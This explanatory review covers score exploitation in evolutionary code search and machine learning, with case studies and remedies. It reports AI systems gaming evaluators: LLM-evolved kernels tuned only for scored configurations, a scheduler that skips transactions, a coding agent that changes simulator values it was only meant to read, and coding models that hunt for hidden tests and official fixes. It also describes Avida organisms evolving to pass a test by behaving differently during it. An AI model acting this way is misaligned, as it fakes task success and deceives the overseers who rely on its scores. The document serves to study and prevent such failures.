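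A kernel reads settings when it runs, such as the grid size or the type of arithmetic. The evaluator scored every variant on a few configurations of these settings, usually three, and gave it zero if any answer was wrong. One more configuration stayed hidden until the search ended.

Of 65 runs, 53 ended with a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the scored configurations. In 37 of those 53, the kernel was also at least 5% faster on the held-out configuration, and in the other 16 (30%) it was not. Gallego audited the 16 and found four kinds of failure. The last two columns of the table give an example of each, with speed as a multiple of the starting kernel's speed.

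| Cause of the failure | Kernels | Example: speed on scored configurations | Example: speed on held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned only for the scored configurations | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers outside the scored configurations | 2 | 36.5 | Wrong answer |
| A strategy that suits only the scored data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Harmless: the hardware was already at its limit | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

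Opus produced the kernel that went from 8.14 to 0.90. One of the kernel's settings, d, was 2 in every scored configuration and 3 in the held-out one. Opus added a fast branch for d = 2 and left the general code slow. The task description prohibited hard-coding such values, but the kernel did not violate that rule because it read d at run time and then checked whether it was 2.

Another of Opus's kernels had no such branch, nor any other suspicious condition in its code. It sped up a subroutine by giving it small private tables, which worked well in the scored mode, where each thread used the subroutine three times. The held-out mode used it fifteen times, so the processor ran out of fast memory and the kernel ran at about a third of its original speed. Opus's reasoning did not mention the held-out mode.

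In the wrong-answer example, Gemini made an error in a constant needed only for a type of arithmetic that no scored configuration used. In the unsuitable-strategy example, the task was to add points into buckets. The scored data spread the points evenly, but the held-out data sent a large share of them to a few buckets, where Gemini's method had to add them one after another.

Twelve of the 16 failures were mild. Those kernels ran at between 0.88 and 1.02 times the original speed, so a user would have lost little more than the promised gain. Of the other four, two gave wrong answers and two ran at a third of the original speed or less.

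The 30% figure also depends on what counts as an exploit. Leaving out the two harmless cases gives 14 of 53, or 26%. However, three of the cryptographic task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake, and four of the winners that passed had a branch written for it. Adding those four to the 14 gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

In a further experiment, Gallego had each model attempt those three tasks twice, once with the original description and once with the held-out configuration removed from it. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winning kernels had a branch for the held-out configuration. None of those four branches appeared after the removal. One new winning kernel did cover the held-out value, because the value is a standard one, but that kernel handled every size equally well.

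This is good evidence that the disclosure caused the branches, but there is less evidence that it raised the pass rate, which was 7 of 9 with the disclosure and 8 of 9 without it. Gallego points to one task on which GPT-5.5's speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 once the description no longer named that configuration. But on the same task, Gemini improved from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from a wrong answer to 2.29. With one run per condition, chance could explain much of these changes.

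Chance also affects which exploit a run finds. When Gallego repeated Opus's run on the task with d = 2, the new winner had no branch on d, but it had tuned only the arithmetic used in the scored configurations, and its held-out speed was almost the same as before (0.89). In another repeated run, Opus produced no win. A language model graded the failures, and a second model, which could not see those grades, agreed on 15 of 21 kernels. The division into four kinds is therefore less certain than the total.

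### How far a reused score can drift

Gallego also proved a limit on how much a score can overstate true performance when a search keeps reusing the same cases. Suppose the N cases are random draws, a candidate's result on one case can vary over a range of width B, and the evaluator has given the search k bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Then, with probability 1 − β, no candidate's score exceeds its true average by more than

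r = B · √( [(k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / 2N )

Each answer from the evaluator lets the search fit the sample a little more closely, and only more cases can offset this. A loop that reveals only whether the new kernel beat the old one still gives the search one bit per round. With ten rounds, three cases and 95% confidence, r is 1.33B, which is larger than the range of possible results, so the formula gives no guarantee about the winner. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 cases, or about 67,000 if the evaluator reports full measurements, as Gallego's did.

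A search designed to inflate its score can do so at the same rate, apart from a constant factor. Suppose a sample of 48 cases is drawn from 12 equally common types that a program can tell apart. By chance, the sample might contain five cases of type 1 and three of type 2. A program that does better on type 1 and worse by the same amount on type 2 then gets a higher score, although its true average is unchanged. If the types are split into six pairs, six comparisons are enough to find which type to favour in each pair. In Gallego's simulations, this raised the score by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, with no real improvement.

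The theorem describes a deliberate strategy, so it shows what is possible but does not predict how often language models will use that strategy. The experiment was easier to exploit than the theorem assumes because each task had only a few fixed configurations, and a program could list them all.

Choosing the held-out configuration from a very large set of values makes it harder for a model to write special code for it. A model can write a branch for every number in a short list of published cryptographic standards, but a few such branches will almost certainly miss a grid size drawn from 100,000 possibilities. Gallego proved that a large set keeps the score inflation from naming specific values small. The proof does not cover strategies like Gemini's bucket method, which named no values and suited only evenly spread data.

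### A scheduler that skipped its work

The number of runs matters as much as the number of cases. Papers on code evolution usually report one run per method, or at most three. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran each of three systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and the same language model for all three systems.

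One task was to order 100 database transactions so that they all finish as soon as possible. The score was a million divided by one more than the total time over three such workloads. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in the schedule, but not that every transaction appeared.

| System | Average score of a single run | Score of the best program in 40 runs | Transactions that program scheduled, of 300 |
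|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | About 255 |
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 |

When three systems were ranked by their best programs, the systems whose programs skipped more transactions ranked higher. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload, and two of its 40 runs ended this way. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two, which gave it a modest lead over the third system, whose best program scheduled every transaction.

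The exploit also distorts the averages. If both one-transaction schedulers scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would rank AdaEvolve last instead of first. Oved and colleagues kept the exploits in their rankings so that readers could compare the rankings with earlier work that used the same evaluator.

If the search finds an exploit in 5% of runs, a researcher who makes three runs has only a 14% chance of seeing it, so a few runs without an exploit are poor evidence that the evaluator is sound.

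Rankings were unstable even on tasks with no reported exploit. In a task about copying data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX had the lowest average score per run but the highest score when only each system's best of 40 runs counted. AdaEvolve ranked first by average and second by best run. More runs can make a comparison fairer, but they also give each system more chances to find a flaw in the score, so the winners need more checking as the number of runs increases.

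### What AlphaEvolve's users met

Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve describe exploits as common, but nobody has published a count. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that exploits were a frequent cause of failure for 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months. One user said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Another reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list "in which it updated the meaning of length". An evaluator that scores a construction by the length of such a list will accept whatever number the program supplies.

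AlphaEvolve's interface includes an AI agent that looks for known kinds of loophole before an experiment starts. It caught many of the common loopholes, but others still appeared during the runs. Users learned to launch a short experiment, inspect the results, correct the evaluator and start again. Many of the 2,300 experiments were therefore restarts of the same problem, so even if someone had counted the exploits, dividing that count by 2,300 would give a misleading rate.

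Georgiev and colleagues describe two sources of loopholes in their work with AlphaEvolve. One was an evaluator that used answers from a cheap and unreliable language model. The other was an evaluator that checked a condition only at selected points, although the condition should hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, but it falls to −1 halfway between them.

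A finer grid makes this harder to exploit but not impossible, because a function can also dip between the new points. The designer can prevent such dips from going unnoticed by limiting the slope as well. If the slope never exceeds L and neighbouring points are a distance h apart, the function cannot fall more than L·h/2 below the lower of the two neighbouring values. With a slope limit of 1 and points 0.1 apart, a function that is at least 0.05 at every grid point cannot be negative between them.

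AlphaEvolve has two modes, and the amount of checking a result needs depends on which one produced it. In search mode, one exact check of the object shows whether it is valid, regardless of how the program found it. An exploit can still waste a run, but the check can prevent a false record.

In generalizer mode, no finite number of checks can establish that the program works for every size. For example, when Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve hints from a published construction, it reproduced the construction and slightly improved the score, but the improvement came only from tricks that happen to work well for small primes.

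The mathematicians used proofs to extend their results beyond the sizes they had scored. One problem was to find small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite grid whose size depends on a prime number. AlphaEvolve's score was based on the average size of its sets over many large primes. When a construction did well, another Google system, Deep Think, tried to derive a formula for its size and prove it. The mathematicians then compared the formula with the computed sizes. In one three-dimensional case, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. The mathematicians checked the proofs in four and five dimensions by hand.

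### A loophole that works for every size

An exploit can also generalise perfectly. In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, Brown, He and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that pair the members of two sets one to one, with none left over. The automatic part of the score measured how close a program came to a perfect pairing.

Some programs listed both sets and paired the first member with the first, the second with the second, and so on. This gives a bijection whenever the two sets have the same number of members, so testing the program on larger sets would only confirm that it works. But the mathematicians wanted a rule that explains why the sets match. They stopped this exploit by telling the model not to list all the members and having a second language model give a score of zero to programs that did.

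A similar exploit then appeared in another problem, where the task was to pair up paths so that two of their numerical properties swapped. One program took a path, computed the first property, and searched until it found a path whose second property had the same value. The program scored almost perfectly but gave no insight into why such a pairing should exist.

The second language model was also an unreliable judge. When Brown and colleagues had it score the same program repeatedly, the scores covered the whole range from lowest to highest. They suggest using language models to filter out obvious cheating and having a mathematician regularly read the top programs. They expect this to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

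### Removing the exploit from the search space

A designer who does not trust the score can limit what a program can change. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027), in *VULCAN*, adopted this approach after trying to evolve rules for a cache, a small fast store that must discard something whenever it is full. Each rule keeps records about every stored object and must report how much memory those records take. The simulator uses that report, without checking it, to calculate how much room is left.

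In a 50-iteration search by Dwivedula and colleagues, evolved rules reported 16 bytes per object while using up to 40. The simulated cache therefore held more than its real capacity allowed and served more requests. In the body of the paper they write that "several" rules did this, but in an appendix they write that all fifty did, so the rate is uncertain. If all fifty did, selection cannot have favoured underreporting rules over accurate ones, because every rule underreported. The language model would then have made the same mistake every time, and the evaluator did not penalise it.

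They also tried a more capable coding agent, which could read the simulator's code and run its own tests. None of its ten rules under-reported memory, but four changed values inside the simulator that a rule is only supposed to read. One had a memory bug in a function that the evaluator never called.

Dwivedula and colleagues then narrowed the search space. In one version, a standard method picked eight objects and the evolved rule chose which of them to discard. This prevented tampering but left little improvement over the standard method. The best rule built on LRU, a common method, reduced misses by 0.05% to 7.76% compared with a simple queue, while LRU alone reduced them by 0.04% to 7.53%.

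In the final system, Vulcan, the language model uses a small language to write a function that ranks all the objects. This language provides no way to alter the records of memory use, which are kept by trusted code that also supplies useful statistics. For some workloads, the resulting rules had half as many misses as existing methods. A restriction can thus remove a known exploit without removing the good solutions, but the designer has to know which parts of the program the search needs to change.

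### Why the rates cannot be averaged

These counts cover only winners, so they show how often a designer who trusts the score will keep a bad result, not how common exploits are among all candidates. The failures were similar in that each winner failed on something the evaluator did not check, such as a rarely used feature, an unscored setting, a missing transaction or a memory report. Most were easy to detect once someone looked. Testing one extra configuration exposed all 16 kernels, and counting the transactions would have exposed the scheduler.

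The main rates of score exploitation are 89% for GenProg (bugs for which its patches passed the tests but none was correct), 30% for the kernels and 5% for AdaEvolve's scheduling runs. Averaging these rates would not be meaningful because each study counted different things.

Part of the difference comes from how the studies defined failure. Qi and colleagues counted a patch as wrong if it gave a wrong answer on any input they could find. Gallego counted a kernel as a failure if it was not at least 5% faster on the held-out configuration, even if all its answers were right. If only wrong answers on that configuration counted as failures, the kernels' failure rate would be 2 of 53, or about 4%.

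The rate depends just as much on which runs are counted in the denominator. The two runs that scheduled one transaction per workload are 5% of AdaEvolve's 40 runs on that task, but 0.3% of the 600 runs in the whole study. Both figures are correct, but they don't apply to a search with a different budget.

The tasks were also not chosen at random. Gallego's held-out configurations differed from the scored ones in ways that would expose shortcuts, and Qi and colleagues examined systems whose reported success had gone largely unchecked. Nobody has randomly sampled the fitness functions that engineers and scientists use, run searches of a fixed size on them and checked every winner. Until someone does, a designer can learn more by checking the winners of a few of their own runs than from any published rate.

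## Whether exploiting a score rules out learning

Some sceptics argue that a system which exploits its score has not learned at all. Their argument has three premises:

1. An exploit shows that the system followed the score and not the intended goal.
2. A system that does this has not acquired the intended skill.
3. Learning means acquiring the intended skill.

If all three are true, the system has not learned.

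### Objections and replies

Selection follows the score in every run, including the successful ones. In the worked example at the start, the run that ended on the right formula used the same selection rule as a run that might have ended on the wrong one. An exploit therefore shows that the score and the goal disagree somewhere, but the run that found it worked like any other. As a sceptic could point out, the goal never guided any run, and successful designers simply had a good score. The same is true of a neural network trained by gradient descent on a loss.

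Another objection to inferring a missing skill from an exploit is that a system can have the skill and still cheat occasionally. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests AI agents that use software tools. In its 2026 results, GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5% of tasks and used an exploit on 0.9%. The sceptic's best reply is that a language model has many skills, while an evolved program usually has one job, so a sorting program that always returns an empty list cannot sort.

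This reply works for the program but not for the algorithm that produced it. Sims's algorithm first evolved creatures that fell over. After Sims changed the test, it evolved creatures that really moved, so it could find the skill once the score rewarded it.

The sceptic's argument is weakest in its definition of learning. Mitchell, Simon and Scott define learning without reference to what a designer intended. A pupil who notices that the longest answer in a multiple-choice chemistry test is usually right has learned something, though not what the teacher wanted to test.

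The sceptic can answer that Mitchell's definition requires a task, and that anyone who says a program "learned to sort" has named sorting as the task. If we could choose the task afterwards, everything would count as learning something; a falling stone would be learning to get closer to the ground. The sceptic's demand for a task is fair, and we can meet it by fixing the task in advance and testing on unseen cases.

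But then the argument proves only that the system did not learn the intended skill. It may have learned something else, and we would need an experiment to find out.

### Ofria's digital organisms

Charles Ofria works with Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Programs that perform certain tasks on the numbers they receive run faster and so replicate faster.

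Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which Ofria wanted to study how these organisms become robust to harmful mutations. To separate robustness from the benefit of doing tasks, he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

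Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then replicated faster than their ancestors in the normal environment. In a slightly different, earlier account in the magazine Discover (2005), the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test.

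Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

This worked because the system ran the test when a mutation occurred, so a lineage needed to be lucky only once per mutation. Suppose a task doubles an organism's replication rate, and a mutant performs it half the time. The mutant has a 50% chance of passing the test by not performing the task. If it passes, its descendants replicate on average 1.5 times as fast as its parent. A mutant that performs the task 90% of the time passes only one test in ten, but its descendants average 1.9 times the parent's rate.

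Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

### Whether the organisms learned to recognise the test

Nothing in these accounts suggests that an individual organism learned. An organism that stopped on certain numbers did so because of its inherited program, and would have done so the first time it encountered them.

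Individual organisms in Avida can learn. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, evolved organisms that had to follow a winding trail of nutrients. One number marked right turns and another marked left turns, but the system chose both numbers at random for each organism, so no genome could store them.

Some organisms always tried the same direction and corrected themselves when they left the trail, and one of these scored 81% on a test trail. Another organism, which scored 98%, left the trail once, stored the number that had preceded its mistake, and turned correctly from then on. Only the second organism changed its behaviour because of its own experience.

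Pontes and colleagues conclude that patterns which stay the same across generations favour reflexes, while learning evolves when patterns change between generations but hold for a while within a lifetime. Ofria's original test inputs never changed, so a reflex was enough. Learning was rare even when the environment favoured it. Of the 900 runs in which the two numbers swapped meanings partway along the trail, only 18 produced organisms with any ability to relearn them.

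The lineage is a more plausible learner in Ofria's experiment. An early paper by Adami and Brown, *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, treats the population as a learner. It defines the "learning fraction" as the share of runs in which almost the whole population can do a task, such as adding two numbers, by a deadline.

By that standard, Ofria's lineages learned to pass the test. The test eliminated variants that revealed a faster rate, and the survivors' genomes retained a response that worked. But the lineages had learned to respond to particular input numbers, not to recognise testing in general. Once the inputs were random, they no longer distinguished the test from normal life, and doing a task only some of the time didn't require them to.

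### Exploits that carry over to new cases

Some exploits work on any number of new cases, while others depend on one accident. In a program-repair experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the evaluator compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and to others in the population, although they were clearly still broken. The other programs got these scores without having acquired anything, including the ability to delete the files.

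| Exploit | Works on new cases from the same evaluator? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures fall over | Yes | Letting them settle before scoring |
| A sorting program returns an empty list | Yes | Checking that no numbers are missing |
| Feldt's brakes overflow the simulator | Often | Correcting the arithmetic |
| Ofria's organisms stop on fixed inputs | Not if the inputs change | Random inputs |
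| Broken programs score well after another deletes the files | Not once the files are back | Protecting the files |

A falling creature relies on real physics, so it would cover ground in an accurate simulator too. If the task is to cover ground in ten seconds, the lineage has learned a method that generalises, even though Sims wanted walking. The case for learning is weaker for Feldt's controllers, because they would fail in any simulator with correct arithmetic.

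We can test whether an exploit reflects learning by running it on new cases. If it keeps working, the search has captured a regularity in the evaluator, much as Ellefsen's networks captured the alternation of food and poison. If it fails at once, the high score was closer to overfitting or luck.

### A correct answer without learning

A run can also succeed without exploiting anything and, arguably, without learning. For example, AlphaEvolve found a procedure for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The evaluator checks it by algebra, which takes about 0.7 milliseconds according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*. A procedure that passes works for every pair of such matrices, so nobody has to infer this from a sample. As with the lens in an exact simulation, there are no unseen cases on which it could fail.

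AlphaEvolve also found 593 points for the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The evaluator checks the distance between every pair of points. The points would be just as correct if blind sampling had produced them, so their correctness is no evidence that the search learned.

The search may still have learned along the way. The earlier test, restarting it without its memory, could show whether it did. A program from AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode is different because it can fail at sizes outside the scored range.

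Exploiting a score and learning are therefore separate matters. Ofria's lineages did both, and a lucky draw that passes an exact check does neither.

### Shortcuts in systems trained by gradient descent

Researchers find the same fault in neural networks trained by gradient descent, so exploits are weak evidence that evolution in particular is a poor way to learn. In neural networks the fault is called shortcut learning, a term that *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) traces to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. Networks with this fault pick up surface regularities in the data instead of the structure of the intended task.

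McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that when BERT, a language model, had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it relied on cues such as shared words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", but the two sentences contain the same words. A network that relies on shared words gets this pair wrong, even if that cue worked well in training.

A related problem, called underspecification, is common across machine learning. Several models fit the training data equally well but behave differently in use, like the rival formulas in the worked example.

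Language models trained with reinforcement learning also exploit their rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers train models on learned or engineered rewards because human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe. Goodhart's law applies to these substitutes as it does to fitness functions.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, compares the 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training made exploits more common, though the evidence comes from one family of models. The survey also warns against pooling rates from different tests, so these figures cannot show whether evolution or gradient descent exploits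 its scores more often.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to look for exploits. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models difficult problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, inspected the files where the version-control system stores its data, and looked through the rest of the computer for newer code or hidden tests.

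Gui argues that this behaviour is a "learned shortcut" from training environments that did leak answers. The explanation is plausible because the behaviour continued where it could not help. A direct test would train one copy of the model in environments that leak answers and another in environments that don't, then compare the two.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examines what a model learns before it starts to cheat. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only once probes also detected that the model had begun to represent the evaluator internally. Further training on instructions and human feedback appeared to strengthen that signal, while safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking. A model can therefore have learned about an exploit without using it, so good behaviour is weak evidence that it has not.

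However, a model that exploits one score may not exploit another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes 21 text games with planted loopholes. A model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole did not predict whether it would exploit another kind, and results varied even among loopholes of the same kind. This counts against treating exploitation as a single general skill.

It is more reasonable to say that BERT learned the wrong rule for the one task where it used a shortcut than to deny that it learned anything about language. A sceptic who accepts all of this and concludes that gradient-trained models don't learn either would have to make that denial.

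### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning on the same reward

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared an evolutionary method with reinforcement learning on the same language model and the same flawed reward. They wanted Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions more concisely, and rewarded it by

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

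If the question is "Name one primary color" and the reference answer is "Red", any three-character answer gets the best possible reward. "Red" and "#%&" score the same, so the reward has an obvious exploit.

Their evolution strategy makes 30 copies of the model in each round and adds random noise to all the weights of each copy. It then scores the copies and updates the original weights θ:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙ · εₙ

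Here N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, and Zₙ is that copy's reward, rescaled so that the mean across copies is zero. The learning rate α sets the size of the update. The update moves the weights in the direction of noise that led to above-average rewards and away from noise that led to below-average ones.

The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question with the model's weights fixed, then changes the weights to make the better answers more likely. It can also subtract a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the original model. The table gives this movement as KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed.

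| Method | Average reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategy, smaller noise | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy, larger noise | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, although it had no penalty and earned similar rewards. The difference isn't explained by the evolution strategy being a weaker optimiser, because on a separate arithmetic puzzle it raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, while GRPO raised it by about 21.

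This is the opposite of what the sceptic would expect, but the experiment was small. The averages exclude the models that exploited the reward, and the table does not show how many there were. The evolution strategy had four runs at each of two settings. A method that exploited the reward in 30% of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of showing no exploits in eight runs.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy is less likely to settle on an exploit because it optimises the average reward of many nearby models. If an exploit scores 1.0 but averages 0.3 when noise changes the weights, and a legitimate solution scores 0.9 and averages 0.85, the evolution strategy will favour the legitimate solution. They acknowledge that the mechanism needs further study.

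If this explanation is right, the protection applies only to fragile exploits. Sims's towers were robust, because most small changes to a tall, rigid creature leave it tall enough to fall a long way. There would be no reason to expect an evolution strategy to avoid an exploit like that.

Later studies have focused on whether evolution strategies damage a model's other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that performance on an earlier task fell under an evolution strategy but stayed stable under GRPO. GRPO had an explicit penalty for drifting from the original model, which may explain part of the difference.

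*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) partly reconciles the results. After training on one task, the evolution strategy had changed the model's outputs less than GRPO had, with a KL divergence of 0.21 against 0.38. But when the researchers trained on several tasks in sequence, the evolution strategy changed the model's outputs on unrelated tasks more than GRPO did. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62, compared with 0.01 under GRPO.

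*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that such drift need not cause forgetting, because large changes to the weights can leave most of a model's behaviour intact. These studies make it less safe to assume that evolution strategies preserve existing skills, but they do not directly test the finding about reward hacking.

### Evaluators that change with the search

Many designers respond to exploits by improving the evaluator, which takes a long time when each real test is slow. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, one large network simulation can take 11 to 27 hours, and an early test of a battery-charging design takes about four days. A faster substitute makes a large search possible, but the search can exploit it.

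They demonstrated this with green fluorescent protein, whose variants differ in brightness. They fitted a substitute evaluator to variants close to the natural protein, then ran a search with it. As the search moved further from that protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

The Janus system evolves the substitute evaluators along with the candidates. A language model writes each evaluator as a program, using knowledge of the relevant science, and Janus fits the program's constants to real test results. Janus gives more influence to evaluators whose recommended candidates do well in real tests. It uses the evaluators only to choose which candidates to test next, and a candidate enters the population only if it passes the real test.

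On five design tasks, Janus needed 59% fewer real tests on average than an otherwise similar search without substitutes to reach 99% of that search's final improvement. The reduction ranged from 17% for an optical device (40 tests instead of 48) to 83% for managing perishable stock (5 instead of 29).

Letting the evaluators evolve also helped. Without this, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on a network task and from 656% to 430% on the optical device. Each version had only three runs per task, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

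Janus assumes that the real evaluator is correct. It would have protected Feldt from a bad approximation of his simulator, but not from the overflow in the simulator itself. With that simulator as the real evaluator, a more efficient search might have reached the exploit sooner.

### Test cases designed to make candidates fail

Another remedy is to search for cases on which the current best candidate does badly. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) combines this with code evolution, using a language model to evolve rules for a task such as packing items into bins. Every five generations, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm looks for a mix of item sizes on which the best rule performs as badly as possible. RAISE then adds that mix to the scored cases and rescores the population.

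The ideal is to find the rule h with the best worst case:

maximise over h: the minimum of score(h, s) over all cases s within distance ε of the training cases

The limit ε keeps the search from choosing absurd cases. In practice, RAISE averages the score over the cases it has collected, because a strict minimum let single outliers dominate selection.

The researchers trained on five cases and tested on five other distributions of item sizes. The table shows the percentage of extra bins used with 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200, so lower is better.

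| Rule | Average extra bins |
|---|---|
| Best Fit, a standard hand-written rule | 1.95% |
| EoH, evolved on fixed cases | 4.78% |
| ReEvo, evolved on fixed cases | 3.79% |
| EoH-S, evolved on 128 varied cases | 1.83% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 2.86% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.67% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.02% |
| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.93% |

The rules evolved on fixed cases did much worse than Best Fit on the new distributions, so they had overfitted the kind of case they were scored on. RAISE did better, but only two of its four settings beat Best Fit. The researchers used ε = 0.002 for their main comparison. That setting also did best on these test distributions, so the comparison somewhat favors RAISE.

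With 1,000 items, Best Fit also remained better than RAISE at three of the four bin sizes, but RAISE won in all eight combinations with more items. The paper's claim that other methods degrade "by up to 19×" comes from comparing EoH's 5.303% with RAISE's 0.273% on one distribution, not from comparing EoH's results before and after the cases changed.

The adversarial search clearly helped, since the average over all sizes rose from 1.95% to 3.60% without it. But it had to stay close to realistic cases. When the researchers removed the step that pulls each new case back towards the training cases, the average rose to 5.96%, which was worse than with no adversarial search.

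RAISE can help when a rule fails on cases that the evaluator left out, as with many of the kernels in Gallego's audit, but it cannot find a flaw in the measure itself. A program that returns an empty list, for example, passes the sorting test on every input, so no harder case exists.

Ofria's experiment needed both kinds of repair. Random inputs stopped the organisms from responding to fixed numbers, but replication rates kept rising until he judged each mutant by the record of its lineage instead of its performance in one test. Before he could make that change, he had to notice that the results were wrong and work out why.
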